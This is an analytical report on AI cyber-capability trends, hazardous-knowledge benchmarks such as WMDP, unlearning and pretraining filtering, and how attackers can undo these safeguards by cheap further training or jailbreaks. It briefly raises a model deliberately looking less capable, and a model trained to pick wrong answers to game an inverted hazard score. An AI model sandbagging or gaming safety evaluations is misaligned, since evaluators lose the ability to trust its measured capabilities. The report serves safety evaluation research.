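AISI measures cyber progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, a measure that doesn't depend on other benchmarks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained challenges, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this "time horizon" is 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

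In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The change raises the implied growth in the horizon over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

General capability grew at a similar pace. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software engineering, and AISI calculates from its results a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. The general ECI gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI finds that the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and when the index was launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. That implies

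doubling time ≈ (5 / 14) × 12 months ≈ 4.3 months.

The small gap between this and AISI's 4.7 months isn't meaningful, because leaving out any one model moves AISI's figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes both general estimates. So up to February 2026, there was no clear sign that cyber skill was growing faster than general capability.

The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes different models comparable but understates what they can do. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that recent models gain the most from the higher limit.

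### Open models with matching cyber scores

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two open models and identifies closed models with similar cyber results. The table adds Epoch AI's general ECI scores, so the comparison provides another check on the link between cyber scores and general capability.

| Open model | General ECI | Cyber test | Closest closed model | General ECI |
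|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 |

In the first three rows, models with similar cyber results are within three points of each other in general capability, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The fourth row is an exception, because DeepSeek V4-Pro has a higher general score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made less progress through The Last Ones. AISI points out that a model may stall there because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the result doesn't show which.

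The open models were closer to the leaders in cyber than in general capability. AISI put them four to seven months behind in cyber, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On the general index, Epoch AI's trend line reached each open model's score about nine months before the model's release. The uncertainty in a typical general score is equivalent to a month or two, so the difference is probably real for the short tasks, where the cyber gap was only four or five months, but it is less clear for the simulated networks.

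### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months. The exact margin is unclear because the tasks were too easy for them. Only six tasks in the collection would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

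The Cyber ECI, which includes harder tests, gives a firmer estimate. Epoch AI compared the models with a straight-line trend in cyber scores since early 2025:

| Model | Ahead of the cyber trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5 | About 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

If the cyber trend rises by 14 points a year, as the general one does, seven months equals about eight points. Both models' intervals are above zero, so both were probably ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap, and direct comparisons are also based on few attempts. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

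Some observers had understandably argued that the two models were about equal. Many early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave the stronger version to selected companies in April so that they could secure their software. Several early comparisons also relied on tests that both models had nearly maxed out. For instance, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, so that test could no longer show a lead.

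The jump is clearest in exploit writing, turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Epoch AI notes that spending on the search also rose sharply, with Anthropic committing up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

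A single cyber score can hide uneven progress. The Cyber ECI consists mostly of tests of exploit writing and related skills, and only one of its benchmarks focuses on defence. A seven-month lead on the index may therefore not extend to everything an attacker or defender does.

### The same models on the general index

GPT-5.5 is the clearer example of cyber skill running ahead of general capability, even though its cyber lead was smaller. Its general ECI is 158.7, compared with 160.1 on Epoch AI's trend for its release date. This puts it about a month behind the trend in general capability and three months ahead in cyber. The general score has a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5, so GPT-5.5 may have been on or slightly above the general trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version released the same day, scored 161.7.

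The comparison isn't possible for Mythos Preview because Epoch AI's September 2026 data include no general score for it. Anthropic built its own version of the index, using many internal benchmarks, and found that general capability had also accelerated. Its models had improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on where the company split the timeline. The estimate for Mythos Preview has a wide margin of error because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. Anthropic's scale also can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

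Part of the cyber jump therefore came with a jump in general capability, but how much is unknown. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead in general capability, its cyber skill was what its overall level would predict, and was unusual only for its release date. If it was one month ahead in general capability, most of the jump was specific to cyber.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic's researchers attribute the jump to general progress. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which followed from improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy." The same improvements made it better at fixing flaws.

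The change from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, to Mythos Preview looks too abrupt for that explanation. When Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same task. Yet on CyberGym, where a model only has to cause a crash, the score rose from 67% to 83%.

Gradual progress can produce a jump like this when success requires many steps in a row. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and any failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed in about 3% of its attempts (0.7¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60%. The Cyber ECI partly allows for this, because its formula lets scores rise much more steeply on some tests than on others, but Mythos Preview was still well ahead of the trend. The Firefox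 count also overstates how widely the skill applies, because Anthropic found that almost every successful run in a standardised version of the test used the same two flaws.

In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge disputes Anthropic's account. Millidge thinks the likely cause of the improvement is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check automatically, not a breakthrough in scale or design. Millidge grants that Mythos was also a much larger model. This is an outsider's inference, but the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview lends it some support. Both versions presumably had the same initial training, so the improvement probably came from later training.

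The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A company could train a model intensively on programming tasks, without any security exercises, and truthfully report that it had not trained the model to hack. Anthropic's models were already strong at programming, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering than their general ECI predicted. That strength can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 came from the same line of models and almost never wrote a working exploit.

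Results from later Anthropic models also suggest a gap between cyber and general ability. Claude Opus 5 has a general ECI of 161.6, less than a point below the highest score in Epoch AI's September data. But Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 has no general score in Epoch's data, so it may simply be more capable overall.

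## Why hazardous knowledge grows with scale, and what breaks the link

Hazardous knowledge grows with model size mainly because the training text contains hazardous material and larger models learn more from that text. When researchers remove the hazardous text before training, hazard scores fall while general ability barely changes. The link between the two therefore comes from how models are usually built, and developers can weaken it.

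Two other explanations would make the link less worrying, because under either one a hazard score could rise without any new hazardous knowledge. Better reasoning may let a model rule out wrong options without knowing the answer, and WMDP and many general exams may reward the same skill at multiple choice. Both effects probably contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because removing hazardous text lowers the scores.

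### Dangerous and ordinary facts in the same text

Keywords alone can't separate hazardous from harmless knowledge, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse dangerous questions.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran into this overlap in *Deep Ignorance* when they built a filter for dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They listed telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched a large collection of web text and found at least two of the terms on 8.42% of pages. In a smaller, higher-quality collection, 9.36% of documents matched, but a trained classifier that judged the matching documents by their content cleared nearly half of them.

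Passages relevant to a dangerous subject also appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which learned basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A developer who deletes only the documents devoted to a dangerous subject will miss those passages.

This overlap explains why a model trained on broad text acquires hazardous knowledge without anyone intending it. But the overlap doesn't show that a model needs the hazardous text to be good at other things.

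### Larger models learn more from the same text

To test the effect of scale, researchers can train models of several sizes, with and without data on a sensitive subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from AISI and SecureBio, did this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on a set without viral proteins.

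The models then predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the team calculated the rank correlation between those predictions and laboratory measurements. The table shows how much that correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

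Models trained without viral data made only 36% of the usual gain on viral proteins (0.071 out of 0.196), though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13% to 60%. So roughly a third of the improvement came from general progress that carried over to viruses, and the rest depended on viral data. Much of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses.

Language models behave similarly to protein models. Rathi and Radford trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out medical text weakened the larger models' grasp of medicine more than the smaller models', compared with unfiltered models of the same size. This is probably because larger models learn more from the same text, so they lose more when it is removed.

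The two experiments show that much of the gain from scale in a subject depends on training data about that subject. That would be hard to explain if the gain came only from better reasoning or test-taking. Neither experiment tracked individual facts, so they don't show directly that larger models remember more rare facts.

### How much comes from the test format

A model that can rule out one of four options and guesses among the rest will score 33%. If it can rule out two, it will score 50%. WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess correctly than they should be. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, without reading the question, scores 46%.

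They also showed three language models the answer options without the questions, and discarded every question that all three got right. This removed 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, leaving 868. If the models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

Skill at taking tests must therefore explain some of the link between WMDP and other multiple-choice exams. It probably explains the largest share among weak models, because the gap between 25% and 46% covers much of the range of their scores. Shortcuts as simple as picking the longest answer can't take a model to 86%, the score of the better open models from 2025.

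Asking the questions without showing the answer options measures recall more cleanly, because the model can't compare the options with each other. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,076 of the biology questions in this form, known as a cloze test. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice.

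Filtering dual-use biology out of the training text lowered scores on both the cloze and multiple-choice versions of WMDP. The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version but scored higher relative to chance on the multiple-choice version, which suggests that part of a multiple-choice score comes from something other than recall. Both scores fell, however, so WMDP does not measure only test skill. Repeating the 2024 comparison of open models with the cloze questions would be a more direct check, because it would show how far the 0.875 correlation for biology falls.

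Rathi and Radford also had their largest models write free answers to common health questions, which another AI model judged. It rated answers from models trained with the stricter form of filtering ten times less correct than those from unfiltered models, and four times less relevant and coherent. The same filtering made no major difference to answers on everyday topics. This result is about medical knowledge, not weapons knowledge, but it shows that removing text from the training data affects more than multiple-choice performance.

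### Why compute is an imperfect stand-in

Among the 2024 models, those trained with more compute usually scored higher on WMDP. But better data and training methods let later models reach the same score with less compute, so a given amount of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed level of knowledge.

The best evidence comes from prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold drop over a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell roughly 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

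The price of a given score falls more slowly over time, from a rate of about 75-fold a year when models first reach it to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology drive the price down.

Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. These findings can be consistent, since a buyer who keeps moving to newer models may pay as much per task as before, even as last year's level of performance becomes very cheap.

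These are all prices for running models, which also reflect profit margins and hardware costs, so they measure progress in training only indirectly. But cheaper hardware can't be the main cause of the price drop, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI performance fell about six times as fast as the price of computing power.

None of the five benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge, and the few WMDP scores for smaller models suggest less improvement. In Li and colleagues' tests in early 2024, Yi-34B scored 76.3% in biology. Meta's newer Code World Model, which is about the same size, scored 78.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Perhaps the amount a model of fixed size can memorise has grown more slowly than its ability to reason. If so, the cost of reaching a given WMDP score would fall more slowly than that of reaching a given GPQA score. But Code World Model is built for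 programming, so a general model of the same size might do better.

A model's score depends on its training as well as its size. Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on WMDP biology, while O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model of almost the same size (6.9 billion parameters) only until it reached about 50%.

Falling costs also spread general capability to ordinary hardware. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models. If hazardous knowledge keeps pace with general capability, it will reach home computers after a similar delay.

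### Removing knowledge after training

The first strong evidence that developers can break the link came with the WMDP test, which Li and colleagues published alongside an unlearning method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

CUT begins by finding a direction in those numbers that represents ignorance of a subject. The team gives the original model two prompts, one calling it a novice at something like "bioterrorism" or "penetration testing" and the other calling it an expert. The difference between the activations is

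*h* = *M*₀(novice prompt) − *M*₀(expert prompt),

where *M*₀ stands for the original model's activations at a chosen layer. CUT then adjusts a copy of the model, whose activations are *M*, to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

forget loss = average over hazardous text of ‖*M*(*x*) − (*M*₀(*x*) + *c* · *h*)‖²

retain loss = average over ordinary text of ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

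The forget loss is small when the copy processes hazardous text as the original would after a push towards the novice, and the retain loss is small when the copy processes ordinary text as the original does. The number *c* sets the strength of the push, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. The procedure changes only three of the model's layers, so it takes little compute.

The team took the hazardous text from passages on hacking on the code-sharing site GitHub and from the research papers behind WMDP's biology questions, but didn't include the questions themselves. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. They left chemistry out because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. They later replaced CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which keeps the two-part loss but pushes activations in a random direction instead of a novice-like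 one.

Li and colleagues compared CUT with three earlier unlearning methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD:

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | None | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
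| Yi-34B | CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

LLMU and SSD lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score more than its WMDP biology score. CUT lowered its biology score by 36.2 points and its MMLU score by only 1.5. CUT also reversed the usual order of Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology. After CUT, Yi-34B scored 34.6 points below the unmodified Zephyr-7B on that test, though it was still 10.5 points ahead on MMLU.

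The average MMLU score hides some damage. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. Those two subjects are the closest to what CUT was meant to remove, but MMLU's questions on them are introductory.

Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this by collecting harmless texts on biology and computing for the retain loss. But they found that CUT worked better with unrelated text, because related text tended to restore the knowledge they were removing. This is strong evidence that hazardous knowledge is entangled with closely related knowledge, even though it separates fairly cleanly from the rest of what a model knows.

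It is less clear that CUT erases knowledge, though two checks suggested that it does. A simple classifier trained to read the right answers from the altered models' activations did only slightly better than chance. The team also tried an automated jailbreak on one biology and one cyber question. It got the answers out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the altered version still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

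However, a model that merely lacked the knowledge wouldn't write gibberish. Zephyr-7B's 29.3% is also well below the 46% that anyone could score by always picking the longest answer, although the 46% may be slightly different for the first version of WMDP. CUT may have disrupted how the model handles the whole subject, leaving some of the knowledge in place but hard to reach.

The distinction is important for open models because anyone with the parameters can train the model further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT doesn't stop a model from relearning what it lost. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind with at most several hundred steps of further training. A low WMDP score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that an open model's knowledge has been permanently removed.

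### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and specialised text.

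The models differed in what the team removed:

| Model | Removed from the web text | Removed from the final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weak filter | 8.42% of documents | 4.96% of documents |
| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents | 9.36% of documents |

The strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from the keyword list. The weak filter kept such documents if the classifier cleared them in the final stage. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

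Filtering reduced the models' cloze scores on WMDP biology to chance. The team saw no loss in abilities outside biology, as measured by MMLU's other subjects and three tests of common sense and language. The effect of filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of dual-use biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

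O'Brien and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied models of only one size, which handled only text and had no training in following instructions. They tested only biology, and only with questions that have fixed answers. The models were also far weaker than the best of their time.

The choice of filter probably inflates the result too. The team took its keywords from WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers, the same literature the test questions came from. A developer who filtered out dangerous biology in general, without a particular test in mind, would probably see a smaller drop in WMDP score.

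Anthropic's first published attempt fits that expectation. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A medium-sized model's WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. The team calls this a 33% reduction because the model's lead over random guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. A model that starts so close to chance has little hazardous knowledge to remove, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model. Results also varied by filter, and one version that used a larger model to double-check flagged documents slightly raised the hazard score.

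Rathi and Radford, also working partly at Anthropic, found a much larger effect by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Training compute was therefore almost useless for predicting how much these models knew about medicine.

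Little is known about filtering in the models people use. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge," from the training data of its open models. One of these, gpt-oss-120b, still scored about as high on WMDP biology as Llama 4 Maverick.

One possible reason is that OpenAI removed only material more dangerous than WMDP covers. Another is that the model reasoned its way to answers from ordinary biology. Without an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter had any effect. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies have the resources for this kind of research but avoid revealing how they train their models.

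A newer approach keeps the hazardous knowledge but stores it separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) introduces GRAM, which gives a model an extra block of parameters for each category of dual-use knowledge and lets text from that category update only that block. The developer can switch blocks off for the public and on for approved researchers. According to AE Studio, which developed the method with Anthropic, one GRAM model can approximate several models trained on separately filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A GRAM model's hazard score would depend on which blocks were on, while its general scores would change little. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any products.

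### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of dual-use biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. A model that can search the web may therefore be much more useful to an attacker than its WMDP score implies, and how useful would depend on its general skill at finding and reading documents. Filtering would then break the link between hazardous knowledge and general capability only for what a model remembers.

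Researchers also disagree about whether knowing less about a hazardous subject makes a model worse at refusing questions about it. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the subject, and proposes labelling dangerous sentences during training instead of deleting them. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained on filtered tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered tokens.

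Finally, a determined user can restore the filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's performance on viruses by training it on the missing proteins, for $47 to $79 in rented computing. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given a suitable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but expect the documents to be the bottleneck. Producing WMDP and its accompanying data cost over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take expertise that few attackers have.

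## Whether these tests measure safety or capability

Across a wide range of AI models, a hazard-knowledge score adds little information beyond a general capability score. It is more informative when a model scores far from what its general capability predicts, or when a developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge. It can't measure safety by itself, because harm also depends on what the model is willing to do and what its users can do with the answers.

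### Redundancy and incentives

Researchers use GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, to study scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisors. GPQA's correlation with general capability among the 2024 chat models was 0.777, and Ren and colleagues called it a "construct redundancy" that measures little beyond general capability. WMDP's correlation was stronger in every field, at 0.875 for biology, yet Ren and colleagues judged tests of this kind "not prone to safetywashing".

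The two verdicts are consistent because Ren and colleagues score every test so that higher means safer. A developer who trains a larger model can expect a higher GPQA score and could advertise it as progress on oversight. The same model will usually answer more WMDP questions correctly, which lowers its inverted score, so scaling up alone gives the developer no WMDP improvement to advertise.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Size of correlation with capability | Safety score as capability rises |
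|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Oversight, using questions about long texts | 0.888 | Improves |
| WMDP biology | Hazardous knowledge | 0.875 | Worsens |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | Improves |
| GPQA | Oversight, using hard science questions | 0.777 | Improves |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | 0.668 | Worsens |

Whether a dangerous-knowledge test is redundant depends on how strongly its scores correlate with general capability, while the incentive it gives developers depends on the direction of that correlation. If the score is inverted, so that less dangerous knowledge counts as better, it gives developers no reason to scale up. But a policymaker may still learn little from it beyond what a general exam already shows.

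Even a very high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same thing. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. A stronger check is to change one score and see whether the other follows. Unlearning cut WMDP biology scores sharply with little effect on MMLU, but both scores should have fallen if the tests measured a single ability. WMDP therefore measures a separate body of knowledge that usually grows with general capability.

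Calling the inverted score "not prone to safetywashing" is still a little generous. A model that guesses at random gets close to the best possible inverted score. A developer could score well by releasing a weak model, damaging a good one, or training a model to pick wrong answers on multiple-choice questions while leaving its knowledge intact. An inverted hazard score therefore needs to be read alongside a general capability score, and preferably a second hazard test in another format.

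Developers can also reassure themselves by comparing their models with those of rivals. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* reports that the model scored 71% on WMDP chemistry, compared with 66% for Nova Premier and 63% for Nova 1.0 Pro, and places its hazard scores within the typical range for frontier models. But that range rises as frontier models improve, so a company's models could stay within it for years while their hazardous knowledge grew with every release.

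### What remains after removing general capability

If hazard tests share nothing except general capability, running a second one adds little. A partial correlation with capability held fixed can check this. Suppose two hazard tests correlate at 0.85 with each other, and at 0.88 and 0.82 with general capability. The partial correlation is

(0.85 − 0.88 × 0.82) / √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.82²)) = 0.128 / 0.272 ≈ 0.47.

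If the two tests had only capability in common, they would correlate at about 0.72, the product of their correlations with capability (0.88 and 0.82). They correlate at 0.85, so they share something else. It could be knowledge of dangerous biology, but it could also be a question format or a set of research papers that some developers included in their training data and others didn't.

The 0.47 is also uncertain. Adjusting for a noisy capabilities score removes only part of the effect of true capability, and the rest adds to the agreement between the hazard tests. If 10% of the variation in the capabilities score were noise, the corrected figure would be about 0.26. With 26 models, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.73.

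Wang and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on their tests of agents' behaviour. They ranked models on each test, subtracted the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores could predict, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, and the result suggests that they measure a real trait that exams like MMLU and GPQA don't capture. When the team resamples each developer's models as a group, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

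In the same analysis, the combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, and none of three safety tests was clearly linked to success after accounting for that score. But with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so weaker links remain possible.

### Residuals and a second dimension of capability

A partial correlation describes a whole group of models. For a single model, the equivalent is the residual.

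Suppose a hazard test has a difficulty of 145 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.10. The logistic formula predicts a score of 62% for a model with a general ECI of 150. If the model scores 80%, its residual is +18 percentage points. An ordinary model would need an ECI of almost 159 to score that high, so on this test the model is about nine ECI points ahead of its general level, or seven to eight months of recent progress.

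Part of a residual is always error. If the model's general ECI could be off by 2.5 points either way, the predicted score could be anywhere from 56% to 68%. On a test of 107 questions, sampling error adds about nine points either way. A residual of +18 is larger than both errors combined, but one of +5 would be too small to distinguish from error.

Residuals on general benchmarks are fairly small. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the ECI, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time, and found that one number per model predicted most scores well. A principal component analysis gave a similar result: the first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and similar in size.

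Epoch AI checked for dimensions beyond the first by comparing the components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the second component was borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and at multi-step office tasks, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

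The number of dimensions an analysis finds depends heavily on its data and its rules for counting them. Zhu cites one study that found three dimensions among 29 models and another, by Maimon and colleagues, that found eight among 60. Wang and colleagues had five measures for 18 models and concluded that they couldn't establish any dimensions.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first dimension. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI considers the second dimension slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become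 exceptional at mathematics.

If the deep reading is right, a developer can't improve a model's science and programming without also making it better at weapons-related tasks. On the contingent reading, hazardous skills can improve faster or slower than general capability, depending on what the developer trains for. The success of filtering and unlearning supports the contingent reading for factual knowledge. Hacking is less clear, because it uses the same programming and planning skills that developers want to improve.

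Epoch AI's second dimension also suggests where to expect large residuals. Cyber tests that require a long attack need the same skills as computer-use tests, so models high on the second dimension should do better on them than their general score predicts. Claude Mythos Preview scores above the cyber trend, which would fit that pattern, but the analysis predates the model and can't confirm it.

A hazard score is most informative when it is far above what the model's general benchmark scores predict. A score close to the prediction adds little information, and a score far below it has many possible causes, including refusals, filtered training data or a deliberate effort by the model to look less capable. A score far above the prediction has fewer explanations. Either the model knows more dangerous material than its peers, it saw the test questions in training, or the general benchmarks understate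 its ability. Each possibility is worth investigating, and evaluators could not have identified any of them from the general score alone.

Evaluators still need to allow for chance. If 50 models each take five hazard tests, about six of the 250 residuals will exceed the upper end of a 95% range even if no model is unusual. A second test in the same field would show which high residuals are real.

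### Does risk rise by default?

Ren and colleagues conclude from the WMDP results that models' potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" as they become more capable. To conclude from this that risk rises by default, one has to assume that hazardous knowledge keeps growing, that it helps people cause harm, and that safeguards don't improve fast enough to compensate. The correlation with capability is strong evidence that hazardous knowledge grows under ordinary training, but it provides no evidence about harm or safeguards.

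The hardest question to settle is whether the knowledge being tested matters. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark of scientific misuse, criticises WMDP for testing only recall, and Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative. But Epoch AI, like Li and colleagues, treats a low score on such tests as reassuring and a high score as ambiguous.

No written test can answer the sceptics' point about equipment, or their other main objection, that some manual laboratory skills come only with practice. Epoch AI thinks both objections have some force but may be overstated. Virologists don't generally rank manual skill above the other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to a suitable laboratory. In June 2025, Epoch AI judged that existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build bioweapons, but couldn't rule it out either. The later laboratory trial with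 novices didn't settle the question.

A model that knows more can still be less dangerous if its safeguards are better. Suppose one model can answer 60% of an attacker's questions and lets 20% of dangerous requests through, while its successor can answer 80% but lets only 5% through. The attacker gets useful answers to 12% of requests from the first model and 4% from the second. If both are open models and the attacker has removed the refusals, the figures become 60% and 80%, and the newer model is more dangerous. Growing knowledge is therefore much stronger evidence of growing danger for open models than for closed ones with effective filters.

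In practice, nobody can do this sum with benchmark scores. Jin and colleagues measure knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of harmful answers separately, and warn against adding them up because they have different units. They also explain how each can mislead. Knowledge alone can overstate risk, because a knowledgeable model may refuse to help. Refusal rates can understate it, since a model that refuses almost every request may still give one very useful answer. Severity covers only the requests the model answered.

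Rising capability can itself lead a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards. In one case, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the model's knowledge and skills had improved to the point that the company could no longer rule out significant help with weapons. A less capable predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had not reached the company's most cautious thresholds.

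### Willingness under pressure

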